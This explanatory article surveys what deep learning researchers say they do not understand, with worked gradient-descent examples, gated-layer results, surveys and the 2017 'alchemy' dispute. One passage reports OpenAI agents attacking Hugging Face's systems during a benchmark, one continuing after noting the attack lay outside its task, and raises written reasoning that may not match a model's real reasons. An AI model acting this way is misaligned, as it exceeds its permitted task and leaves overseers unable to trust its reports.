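# Deep learning in the 2020s: rapid progress and what its researchers say they do not understand

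## What deep learning is and what it would mean to understand it

Deep learning is a way of making computer programs by training neural networks with many layers on examples or feedback, instead of writing the rules by hand. A neural network is a large mathematical function. It takes in numbers that represent a photograph, a sentence or a position in a board game, and puts out numbers that represent a label, the next word or a move. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Large models have billions or trillions of parameters.

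Engineers arrived at most of the field's techniques by trial and error. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) describes researchers copying what worked for others and adding tricks of their own, some of which probably do nothing. Simon, Kunin and colleagues, who believe an explanation is coming, concede in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that theory plays little part in daily practice. Researchers disagree about how much remains unexplained and whether the gap matters, partly because they differ on what an explanation would have to cover.

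### The 2020s in brief

Most of the models at the centre of the debate are transformers, a type of network suited to sequences such as the words of a sentence. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017. In 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion parameters trained to predict the next word of a text. In November 2022 OpenAI opened ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a similar model, to the public.

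Scores on a mathematics benchmark give one measure of the pace since then. In July 2025 Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) of 50 research-level problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records 2% for xAI's Grok 4 that month. If a user's entry on the forecasting site Manifold, in *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, is right, the best score on the day of the announcement was 6.25%, or three of the 48 problems that Epoch AI kept private. By January 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 15 of the 48, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 97.6% for its newest model in *GPT-6 Astra*.

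The first and last scores in that series come from slightly different versions of the test. Epoch corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven in June 2026, according to the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, so some of the rise may reflect repaired questions. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and, according to Epoch AI's post on the original set, *FrontierMath Tier 4*, has access to 28 of the 48 private problems, with solutions. This is less worrying because OpenAI's models are not alone at the top. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Epoch measured 88% on the corrected set for a model from Anthropic, a rival company.

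The benchmark is now of little use for measuring further progress. QbitAI (量子位), a Chinese technology outlet, reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that by 12 September AI systems had solved every problem in it at least once and Epoch had declared it saturated. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a newer Epoch benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. On 6 October OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a large batch of an internal model's results on open problems.

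### How a network learns

Simon and colleagues describe a deep learning system by four components: an architecture, data, a task and a learning rule.

The architecture is the form of the function. In a simple network, each layer multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sums, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without this fixed function, a stack of layers could compute nothing more than a single layer can. The data are the examples, such as a million photographs, each with the correct label. The task is expressed as a loss, a number measuring how wrong the network's outputs are, which training is meant to reduce. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next.

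Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent. Training starts from random parameter values, so the outputs are useless at first. The computer then calculates a slope for each parameter, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter alone increased slightly. It changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process. Settings that people choose before training begins, such as the number of layers or the learning rate (which controls the size of each step), are called hyperparameters.

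### A network with one parameter

The smallest possible case has a single parameter w and computes y = wx. Suppose the training data are one point, x = 1 and y = 2. The squared loss is (w − 2)², and its slope is 2(w − 2). Let w start at 0 and the learning rate be 0.1. Each step then subtracts 0.1 times the slope from w.

| Step | w | Loss | Slope | Next change to w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 | +0.4 |
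| 1 | 0.4 | 2.56 | −3.2 | +0.32 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 1.64 | −2.56 | +0.256 |
| 3 | 0.976 | 1.05 | −2.05 | +0.205 |

Each step closes a fifth of the remaining distance to 2, so after t steps w is 2(1 − 0.8ᵗ), which is about 1.98 after twenty steps. The effect of the hyperparameter is just as easy to work out. A learning rate of 0.5 would take w to 2 in one step, a rate of 1 would make it alternate between 0 and 4 forever, and any higher rate would move it further from 2 with every step.

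A low loss on the training data does not guarantee a good answer on a new input. Performing well on examples that were not in the training data is called generalisation. With w at 2, the network gives 6 for x = 3, which is correct if the underlying rule is y = 2x. But the training point (1, 2) also fits the rule y = x + 1, for which the correct answer is 4. Further training on that point alone would not show which rule is right.

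Real models can also fail on new inputs, but longer training sometimes fixes this. Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards of OpenAI wanted to know how many example sums it would take to train a language model to add any two numbers. According to MIT Technology Review, their models at first memorised the sums in the training data and got new ones wrong. Then the researchers accidentally left some runs going for days instead of hours, and found that a model had learned to add.

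### What is visible and what is missing

The people who train even the largest models can record every parameter, slope and loss value at every step, just as in the one-parameter example, so the phrase "black box" is misleading in that respect. (Many companies keep the parameters of their best models secret, but that is a commercial decision, not part of the scientific problem.) Simon and colleagues write, "Nothing about the learning process is hidden." They attribute the difficulty to complexity, since billions of parameters influence one another through data that nobody has managed to characterise simply.

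Deep learning lacks an explanation of the networks that training produces. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note that fewer than 100 lines of code, which students can follow, can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Anyone with a copy of the trained network can inspect all of its millions of parameters, but nobody the two researchers know can say how it tells a cat from a dog, beyond pointing to the parameters and the arithmetic.

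We have this kind of understanding for y = wx. Training succeeds because the loss is bowl-shaped, with its one lowest point at w = 2. The trained network doubles its input. A formula gives the value of w after any number of training steps, without running them. For a large network, we have no comparable account of why training succeeds, what the trained network computes, or what its weights will be after a given number of steps, and these are separate problems.

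### Method, mechanism and prediction

People use the sentence "nobody knows how it works" for three different gaps in knowledge.

One question is why a training method produces a network that works on new data. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, gave MIT Technology Review the example of a model that learns to solve math problems in English, reads some French literature, and can then solve math problems in French. The definition of gradient descent does not make that outcome obvious. Hattie Zhou, a researcher at the University of Montreal and Apple, recalled in the same article that her teachers showed her how to train such models, but when she asked why the procedure worked, she was told there were no good answers.

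Adding a second parameter shows why the question is hard. Suppose the network computes y = ax + bx², with the same training point (1, 2). Any a and b that add up to 2 now give a loss of zero, so the network is overparameterised, meaning that it has enough parameters to fit its training data in many different ways. These solutions give different outputs on new inputs. At x = 2 the output is 4 if a = 2 and b = 0, but 8 if a = 0 and b = 2. Gradient descent starting from a = b = 0 raises both parameters equally and ends at a = b = 1, which gives 6. Starting from a = 1 and b = 0, it ends at a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, which gives 5. All these solutions fit the data, and the form of the function, the starting point and the update rule determine which one training reaches. A tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well is called an inductive bias. It can be worked out by hand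 for a network with two parameters, but not for one with billions, which classical statistics would suggest should memorise its data. For such a network, the question of method is largely about what the inductive bias is and why it so often suits the tasks that people care about.

The question of mechanism is what a particular trained network computes when it produces an output. In Lillicrap and Kording's simple example, a network labels a photograph "cat", and explaining the mechanism would mean identifying which features of the image led to that label and through what intermediate steps.

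Prediction here means saying what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Early in 2024, Lauro Langosco of the University of Cambridge told MIT Technology Review that nobody would know what GPT-5 could do until OpenAI had trained and tested it. Progress in mathematics suggests that prediction is still difficult. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* (2026) recounts that about five years earlier, OpenAI's researchers celebrated a model that scored 55% on a test of grade-school problems, on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. It reports that progress since then has exceeded even the researchers' expectations.

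Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. Mikhail Belkin of the University of California, San Diego, suspects that large models tend to settle on the smoothest pattern that fits the data. Proving this would answer much of the question of method for a whole class of networks, but it would not show what any one of them responds to in a photograph of a cat. A researcher might also trace every operation by which a model adds two numbers and still not know why training produced that procedure instead of a table of memorised sums. Prediction is possible without either kind of explanation. Babylonian astronomers forecast eclipses from recorded cycles long before anyone had a theory of gravity. Similarly, a scaling law is an empirical formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, its data or the computation spent on it. Barak observed that even in hindsight it is not straightforward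 to explain why certain capabilities appeared when they did.

In practice, the questions are related. Belkin thinks it is very hard to know what to expect from these models without some fundamental theory. In effect, he hopes that explaining the method will lead to better predictions. Simon and colleagues expect a theory of training to help mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal processes that produce a trained network's outputs. These are still hopes, though, and progress on one question is not in itself progress on the others.

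Lillicrap and Kording link understanding a system to being able to describe it compactly. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. For the board game Go, no one has found a short rule that gives the value of a position, despite a long tradition of instruction books. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that capable networks are like Go, because most of the information in them comes from the world, which is full of particulars. No general principle implies that balloons are made of rubber or foil, or that clowns often hold them. They also point to attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. These attempts had trouble getting below about 100,000 parameters, and the smaller networks were no easier for a person to read. If Lillicrap and Kording are right, there may be no short explanation of how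 a capable model works. They wrote before much of the work in mechanistic interpretability, and they allowed that someone might yet find a useful intermediate language for describing networks. In the meantime, they advised studying the learning rules, which fit into a few pages of code.

Simon and colleagues want a coarser description, with laws for aggregate quantities, much as statistical mechanics describes a gas without following every particle. They note that a map at the full resolution of the world would be as large as the world and of little use. Lillicrap and Kording had already rejected the gas analogy for brains because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable, while each cell may be unique and carry a lifetime's history. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Simon and colleagues chiefly want a theory of training, though they hope it will also explain the network's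 internal representations, while Lillicrap and Kording's doubts concern trained networks. One could consistently expect a physics of how networks learn without expecting a short account of what any one of them has learned.

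## What leading researchers say they do not understand

Leading researchers have said in technical papers, public talks, television interviews and company essays that they do not understand deep learning. Some of these statements are about method, some about mechanism and a few about prediction. Most of the researchers also qualify their statements in ways that headlines leave out.

### Why a method works

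*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020), a short technical paper, ends with one of the plainest admissions of not understanding. Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer at Google, compared several designs for one of its parts, the feed-forward layer. The standard design takes a list of numbers x, which represents one position in a text, and multiplies it by a matrix of parameters W₁ to get a longer list. It then replaces negative entries with zero, an operation called ReLU, and multiplies the result by a second matrix W₂ to return to the original length. In symbols, the output is max(0, xW₁)W₂.

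A gated layer computes two lists from x instead of one, xW and xV. It applies a fixed function to the first list, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and then applies W₂. In the original gated design, from 2016, the fixed function turns every number into one between 0 and 1, so each entry in the first list controls how much of the matching entry in the second gets through. If an entry of xV is 6, a matching value of 0.95 lets 5.7 through, and a value of 0.05 lets through only 0.3. Training adjusts both W and V, so the network learns what to let through and when. Shazeer kept the multiplication and tried other fixed functions. His SwiGLU layer uses Swish, which turns 3 into about 2.86 and −3 into about −0.14.

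A gated layer has three matrices instead of the standard two, so to keep the comparison fair, he shortened its inner list from 3,072 numbers to 2,048, which gives both kinds of layer about 4.7 million parameters. He then trained otherwise identical transformers to fill in missing stretches of text and measured their loss on text he had kept out of the training data.

| Layer | Fixed function | Gated? | Loss on new text |
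|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (standard) | negatives become zero | no | 1.677 |
| GELU | smoothed ReLU | no | 1.679 |
| Swish | Swish | no | 1.683 |
| GLU | squeeze between 0 and 1 | yes | 1.663 |
| Bilinear | none | yes | 1.648 |
| ReGLU | negatives become zero | yes | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | Swish | yes | 1.636 |
| GEGLU | smoothed ReLU | yes | 1.633 |

All five gated layers beat all three ungated ones, but the gain is modest. Assuming natural logarithms, a fall from 1.677 to 1.633 means that the model typically gave the right piece of text about 4.5% more probability. The gain is unlikely to be luck, because in shorter runs, which he repeated four times for each design, the best gated layer led the standard one by 0.055, while repeat runs of either design varied by about 0.005. The bilinear layer multiplies two lists and has no fixed function, yet it achieves about two thirds of the improvement,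 so most of the benefit seems to come from the multiplication.

Shazeer knew exactly what he had changed and how much it helped, but he could not explain why multiplication should help. "We offer no explanation as to why these architectures seem to work," he wrote, and he credited their success, like everything else, to "divine benevolence".

Other developers used the layer anyway. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen, the language-model families of Google, Meta and Alibaba, among its adopters. Six years after the original paper, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) offered a partial explanation in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*. The loss can be pictured as a valley that is steep from side to side and almost flat along its length. The learning rate must be small enough to avoid overshooting in the steep direction, which makes progress along the flat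 direction slow. The condition number measures how much steeper the valley is across than along, and the number of training steps needed grows roughly in proportion to it. For n training examples of d numbers each, Lyu and colleagues derive a condition number of order n/d for the ordinary layer and n/d² for the gated one, so the gated network should train faster.

Their proof covers two-layer networks with random inputs and an idealised kind of training in which the parameters barely change. They also ran experiments on larger models, including GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. At the same training loss, gated and ungated networks did about equally well on new data. Gating seems to speed up the fitting of the training data without helping the network generalise from it. In the 2020 figures, the gated layer's lead shrank from 0.055 to 0.044 when training ran eight times as long. This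 is compatible with the ungated network slowly catching up, although other causes are possible.

In March 2024 Mikhail Belkin told MIT Technology Review that researchers are "not completely ignorant", but that theory is far behind what the models can do, and that he finds their ability to learn language very mysterious. His idea that large networks settle on smooth patterns "seemed to explain the basics of why it worked", he said. Then other people built models that could speak 100 languages, and he concluded that "we understand nothing at all". He was exaggerating, since he laughed as he said it and had already denied complete ignorance, but his serious point was that an explanation that suited simpler models did not extend to language models.

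His collaborator Daniel Hsu of Columbia University said that researchers have better intuitions than before but are still far from explaining everything. Chiyuan Zhang co-wrote an influential 2016 paper, "Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization", and republished it in 2021 with "(Still)" added to the title. Asked whether the title held in 2024, he answered "Kind of yes and no", because progress had probably raised more questions than it had settled. Alicia Curth, a statistician at Cambridge, accepted that much about large models remains unexplained but thought that existing mathematics would be enough to explain it.

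### What a trained network is doing

At a talk in Palo Alto in May 2023, the host asked Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, whether ChatGPT had ever surprised him by working better than expected, given that he had built it. Sutskever said it had, of course, because "we did not build the thing". OpenAI had built "a process which builds the thing", and he said the resulting model was so mysterious that one could study it for years. In other words, the model's abilities surprised him because nobody had designed its internal workings. The quotations come from a transcript that Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, gave to VentureBeat.

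Geoffrey Hinton drew the same distinction on American television that October. In CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of advanced AI* (2023), the interviewer, Scott Pelley, objected that people must know how these systems work, since people designed them. Hinton replied that people had designed only the learning algorithm, and he likened this to designing the principle of evolution. The algorithm, applied to data, produces complicated networks, and "we don't really understand exactly how they do those things." He had just said that researchers have a very good rough idea of what a network is doing, but that when it becomes complicated, they know no more about it than about what is going on in a person's brain.

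Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". When a model summarises a financial document, he wrote, nobody can say "at a specific or precise level" why it chooses one word over another, or why it sometimes makes a mistake when it is usually right.

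He also said that Anthropic, his company, had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model. Features are combinations of artificial neurons that correspond to recognisable concepts. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more features. On those figures, Anthropic had identified at most about 3% of the concepts in the medium-sized model. It had traced only a small number of the circuits that connect them.

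Amodei calls this ignorance essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. In a footnote to the essay, he makes a milder claim, comparing models to economies, snowflakes and human evolution, which people understand in principle but not in detail. The two remarks are compatible because hardly anything on his list is a product that a company designed and sold. But the footnote is closer to what Hinton said, and it describes the state of knowledge better than the bare sentence that newspapers repeat.

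In September 2026, the day after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, VandeHei and Allen (2026) brought the subject to a political readership in *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios. They wrote that the people building AI admit they cannot fully control it because they do not fully understand it. This is the columnists' own summary, and the people they quote make narrower claims. Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, told them that developers cannot design a model's specific behaviours as they can with ordinary software: "you're sort of growing it." Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its safety methods, wrote that "alignment auditing is starting to get really hard". Alignment auditing means checking whether a model has goals or habits that its makers did not intend. Hubinger wanted new techniques for it, such as ones that look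 inside the model.

Much of this testimony overlaps. Amodei also describes models as grown, a phrase he takes from his co-founder Chris Olah. People in a small field may share a metaphor because they have read one another, so the metaphor is weaker evidence than the more specific statements, such as the count of features or Hubinger's complaint about his own work.

### What the next model will do

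Fewer of the famous statements are about prediction, and some that seem to be are about AI's wider effects. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a preview of Astra that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". VandeHei and Allen quote this as part of their case, but Altman was talking about what extremely capable AI will do to the world. Someone could understand a network perfectly and still not know what those consequences will be. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (3 October 2026), Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%. This forecast is about humanity, and it too goes well beyond what a model will be able to do after training.

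Amodei argues that developers cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour that they did not intend, because they do not understand the mechanisms that would produce it. MIT Technology Review reported in 2024 that many of GPT-4's abilities had surprised even its developers.

### What surveys of researchers show

The views of a few famous researchers might not be typical of the field. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed a much larger number of researchers since 2016. For the 2023 edition, it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods gives the response rate as 15%. The organisers showed most questions to a random subset of respondents so that they could include more questions.

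*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked researchers whether, for typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028, it will be "possible for users to know the true reasons for systems making a ...". "True reasons" meant that the AI correctly explains its internal decision-making in a way humans can understand, whether or not the decision is right. Of the 912 people who answered, 20% thought this more likely than not. The median answer was "unlikely", defined as a probability between 10% and 40%.

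This is a demanding test because the question is whether ordinary users will get a correct explanation from the system itself. A respondent could answer "unlikely" and still expect specialists with the right tools to work out the reasons. The answers are also forecasts, and AI Impacts warns that its respondents have no special skill at forecasting. Still, few of them expected typical systems to pass this test within five years. The median answer from another group of about 650 was an even chance that at least some systems in 2043 could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. Part of that greater optimism may come from the wording, because "at least some" systems is a lower bar than "typical" ones. In the same set of questions, 69% thought it likely or very likely that systems in 2043 would frequently surprise people.

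People who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part in the survey. AI Impacts checked for this bias on a different question, about the risk of human extinction, by looking only at respondents who had given little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median answer was the same as the median for all respondents. This is some indirect evidence that the bias didn't affect the question about true reasons.

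AI Impacts published the next edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that the organisers collected the answers in December 2024 and that 10% of those they invited responded. The article gives no new figure for the question about true reasons.

The new edition shows how unsure researchers are about prediction. Respondents gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. That date was 2059 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. When asked instead when machines would be able to take over every occupation, respondents answered 2098. The two events sound nearly the same, yet the dates are 56 years apart. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so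 large. If respondents had a worked-out model of how AI progresses, a change of wording should not have moved the date so far.

### Why researchers admit it so freely

In older kinds of engineering, such an admission would count against a design. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, a machine ethicist, told VentureBeat that engineers can plan a dam of any size because theory covers the behaviour of the water. An engineer who said that nobody knew why a dam would hold would not get to build it. Shazeer could joke about having no explanation without weakening the case for his layer, because that case rests on a table of measured losses. Anyone with enough computing power can check them, and an explanation would not have changed them.

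In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt complained that machine learning papers often fail to separate explanation from speculation. They thought researchers with good results felt free to add untested explanations of what had caused them. One of their examples was batch normalisation, a popular technique that rescales the numbers inside a network during training. The Google researchers who introduced it in 2015 said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", roughly the tendency of each layer's inputs to keep changing as the earlier layers learn. Lipton and Steinhardt objected that the 2015 paper presented this as fact without defining the term precisely enough to test the claim.

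Shibani Santurkar and colleagues had tested a version of the claim that batch normalisation works by stabilising layers' inputs a little earlier that year, in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* They added random noise after the rescaling to make the inputs shift again, and the networks still trained nearly as well as with ordinary batch normalisation. The technique worked, but the stated reason for it was probably wrong. An appeal to divine benevolence seems better than a wrong explanation, because it could not mislead anyone into thinking the question was settled. Lyu and colleagues had a clearly open problem to work on partly because nobody had offered a plausible explanation for it.

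A less flattering explanation is that mystery is good for business. Xataka, a Spanish technology site, suspects this of Anthropic, which has built much of its brand on safety and on looking inside models. It suggests that the more mysterious and powerful the models seem, the more valuable a company that claims to control them becomes. Amodei's essay gives some grounds for this suspicion. He uses it to advertise jobs, to argue for controls on chip exports to China, and to announce that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage. But he also describes how the lack of understanding limits the models' use. Businesses keep them out of some financial and safety-critical work because nobody can set firm limits on their errors, and the law rules them out where a lender must be able to explain a mortgage decision.

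The suspicion can be checked against speakers who had different things to gain.

| Speaker | Date and setting | Position at the time | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shazeer | February 2020, technical paper | Researcher at Google | Method |
| Sutskever | May 2023, public talk | Chief scientist of OpenAI | Mechanism |
| Hinton | October 2023, television | Retired from Google | Mechanism |
| Belkin | March 2024, magazine interview | University professor | Method |
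| Amodei | April 2025, essay | Chief executive of Anthropic | Mechanism |
| Hubinger | September 2026, social media post | Team leader at Anthropic | Mechanism |

Hinton is the hardest researcher for a sceptic to dismiss as a salesman. Xataka notes that he left Google in 2023 to speak freely and takes no money from any company that makes generative AI. He thinks that AI might take over from people and wants governments to regulate it, which gives him a reason to stress what is unknown, but not a commercial one. Xataka also defends Olah against the charge of salesmanship, because he has spent years publishing technical results. That defence is less convincing, since Olah co-founded Anthropic and the company advertises the research he leads. His published results still deserve weight, whatever his motives, because other people can examine them.

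University researchers have no product to sell, but they benefit from open problems. A paper that explains something has to begin by establishing that it was unexplained, as the one by Lyu and colleagues does. Competition for credit also limits exaggeration, because a rival who already had the explanation would gain more credit by publishing it than by keeping quiet. Curth's dissent shows that some academics are willing to call a mystery overblown.

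The respondents to the AI Impacts survey had the least to gain, since none of them could win publicity by answering "unlikely". They were also not especially inclined to see AI as frightening or magical. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that about 55% of the 671 people asked attributed public concern about AI's future risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of the research. Commercial interest may well explain why a chief executive publishes an essay about ignorance and why it gets so much attention, but it does not explain why people without that interest, asked separately, describe much the same gap in understanding.

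Gilbert suspects that the people building these systems are sincere, rather than marketing them. He told VentureBeat that they "actually think that what they're doing is magical". Sutskever's language gives this some support. In the same Palo Alto talk, he mentioned the Philosopher's Stone and compared training to alchemy, a comparison that had already caused a quarrel in the field after a speech in 2017. On this view, the builders enjoy the mystery too much to be good judges of how much is unexplained.

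### What the companies may know privately

The leading companies may understand some things that public research has not explained, since outsiders cannot see everything they know. The surveys do not show whether this is the case. According to Portfolio, the AI Impacts researchers think their sample includes too few people from the frontier companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which the survey draws its names.

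Secrecy probably matters most for prediction. A company that has trained hundreds of models can compare them to forecast the next one, using records that no university has. Langosco commented on GPT-5 as an outsider and could not vouch for OpenAI's internal forecasts. Sutskever had access to those forecasts, so the surprise he described is better evidence.

A company's private knowledge of method may consist largely of recipes. A company can find out which of the field's many tricks matter by removing them one at a time, and it has good commercial reasons to keep the answer to itself. That knowledge would be valuable, but like Shazeer's in 2020, it would be a reliable record of what works. Barak was on a year's secondment from Harvard to OpenAI when he spoke to MIT Technology Review, so he had seen both university and company research. He still talked of "a lot of experimental results that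 we don't completely understand".

The companies' behavior makes it less likely that any of them has secretly worked out how its models work. Anthropic does have a motive to withhold findings, because it has commercial plans for interpretability. But VandeHei and Allen report that every frontier company now pays a team to work out what its own AI is doing, and Hubinger was asking for new techniques in the same week. Companies might exaggerate their ignorance in public, but they would be less likely to keep funding research into questions they had already answered.

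Full access does not guarantee understanding either. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to solve a benchmark. Outside investigators could read the agents' written reasoning. In one passage, an agent noted that the attack was outside its intended task and decided to continue because its peers were doing it. But there was so much material that the investigators had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents", as VandeHei and Allen quote them. The record also cannot prove that the written reasons were the real ones. Google DeepMind is developing tools to detect when a model's stated reasoning differs from its internal state. AI Impacts raised the same problem when it asked researchers about true reasons.

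## The dispute over whether the field is alchemy

In December 2017 NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, gave its Test of Time award to Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, for a paper published ten years earlier. Rahimi said in the acceptance speech, which the two had prepared together, that machine learning had become alchemy. Yann LeCun, Facebook's director of AI research, published a rebuttal the next day. Researchers have used the word ever since, some as an insult and others, like Sutskever, with evident pleasure.

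### What Rahimi and Recht objected to

They used "alchemy" to mean getting results by trial and error without knowing why they occur. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* reports that Rahimi credited alchemists with metallurgy, glass-making and some medicines, just as he credited machine learning researchers with programs that beat people at Go. But alchemists also believed they could turn base metals into gold, and later scientists had to dismantle their theories. Rahimi pointed out that machine learning systems were starting to govern healthcare and could influence elections. He wanted such systems "built on top of verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge".

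Several of his examples concerned gradient descent. In one, it stalled before reaching a minimum on a tiny two-layer linear network. The task had a condition number of 10²⁰, meaning that the loss was that many times steeper in one direction than in another. A colleague thought this suspiciously high, with some reason, since computers normally store numbers to about 16 significant digits at most. A week later, Rahimi and Recht posted *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), which reported similar behaviour at a condition number of 10⁵.

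A simple valley shows how 10⁵ can be enough. Suppose the learning rate is set so that one step in the steep direction reaches the valley floor. Each step then covers one hundred-thousandth of the remaining distance along the valley, so after 100,000 steps 37% of the original distance is left. Someone watching the loss would see a sharp fall and then an almost flat line, and could easily conclude that training had finished.

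Another example was a training run that broke when a software change altered how it rounded numbers. The cause was ordinary. The run used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent slopes. Adam estimates that size from a running average of the squared slopes. At each step, the new average is β₂ times the old one plus (1 − β₂) times the latest squared slope, and β₂ is usually 0.999. The new rounding turned 0.999 into exactly 1, so the average stayed at its starting value of zero whatever the slopes were, and the program divided by zero. This can happen in coarse number formats such as bfloat16, which is common in deep learning. The nearest bfloat16 values to 0.999 are about 0.996 and 1, so cutting off the extra digits gives 0.996, which does little harm, but rounding to the nearest value gives 1.

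Rahimi and Recht accepted that this was a software bug and not a weakness of gradient descent. The bug slightly weakens their argument, because somebody found the cause within days by normal debugging. They stood by two other cases, where changing only the order in which a program adds numbers had led gradient descent to a very different solution. The order matters because computers round after each addition. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

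They also suspected that gradient descent has a good reputation partly because people adjust networks until it can train them. The designs that remain in use therefore suit gradient descent, and a faster procedure may reach a lower loss on the training data but still do worse on new data.

In the addendum, Rahimi and Recht asked for more effort on explanation without slowing invention. They wrote that "the most important part of rigor is better empiricism", which surprised readers who had expected a plea for theorems. They wanted controlled experiments like those of physicists instead of "trying things until they work". They added that they had not meant "alchemy" as a pejorative. That is hard to reconcile with the speech, which contrasted alchemy with the knowledge a society should want behind its healthcare, and LeCun had good reason to hear an accusation.

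### LeCun's reply and Rahimi's answer

LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He agreed that understanding is good but said that inventing new methods is good too, and he argued that in the history of technology the invention has almost always come before the theory. His examples were optics, which came after the lens and the telescope; thermodynamics, after the steam engine; aerodynamics, after the aeroplane; information theory, after radio and data communication; and computer science, after the computer. He said this happens because theorists are drawn to simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has become important in practice.

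LeCun thought the opposite attitude was dangerous because it had already done damage. A neural network's loss can have many dips instead of one bowl, so nobody could prove that training would find a good solution. He said this led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years, even though they worked well, for methods with bowl-shaped losses and guarantees. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. His list of the safer methods included "1957-style random feature methods", a jab at the prize-winners, who had won for a paper on random features. That technique sets the early part of a model to random values and trains only the last step, so the loss has a single bowl again.

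The lost decade almost certainly had causes besides a lack of proofs. The network that won researchers over in 2012 needed graphics processors far faster than anything available in the 1990s and more than a million labelled photographs. Still, if researchers had waited for proofs, they would have missed that result, which is enough to support LeCun's argument.

*Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017), a blog post from the same week, argues that the field had begun to dismiss good ideas because they did not top a benchmark, just as it had once dismissed good ideas because they lacked proofs. Its example is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network learns to make images while another learns to tell them from real ones. The blogger thought the original GAN paper would have been unpublishable in 2017 because its pictures were no longer pretty enough.

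LeCun advised Rahimi to work on the theory himself instead of complaining that others had not. He wrote that criticising practitioners for lacking a theory was like criticising the steam engineer James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz, physicists who later worked on heat and energy.

Rahimi replied within hours in *Response to Yann LeCun*. He admitted that a colleague, Moritz Hardt, had given him the same advice a year before and that the task had overwhelmed him. He agreed that alchemical methods are important and said that "Math for math's sake won't help". He now described the problem as one of teaching. People like LeCun had developed good intuitions about what would work by running many experiments, he said, but newcomers heard only about entire models, never about small building blocks, so the field looked like magic to them. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that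 would let experts pass on their intuitions.

LeCun accepted the point about teaching but doubted that simple theorems about neural networks exist. According to Synced, he compared the problem to the motion of three bodies under gravity and to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing liquids and gases. Physicists know the rules in both cases but have no general formula for what happens. The comparison is apt because the rules of training are known too, but it does not rule out what Rahimi requested. He was asking for cases comparable to steady flow through a straight pipe. The Navier–Stokes equations have an exact solution for that flow, and students learn a lot about fluids from it.

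### What batch normalisation does

Batch normalisation was one of the speech's main targets. Rahimi and Recht claimed that nobody understood it. Rahimi had also meant to say that it "works amazingly well in practice", but according to the addendum he panicked on stage and left the sentence out.

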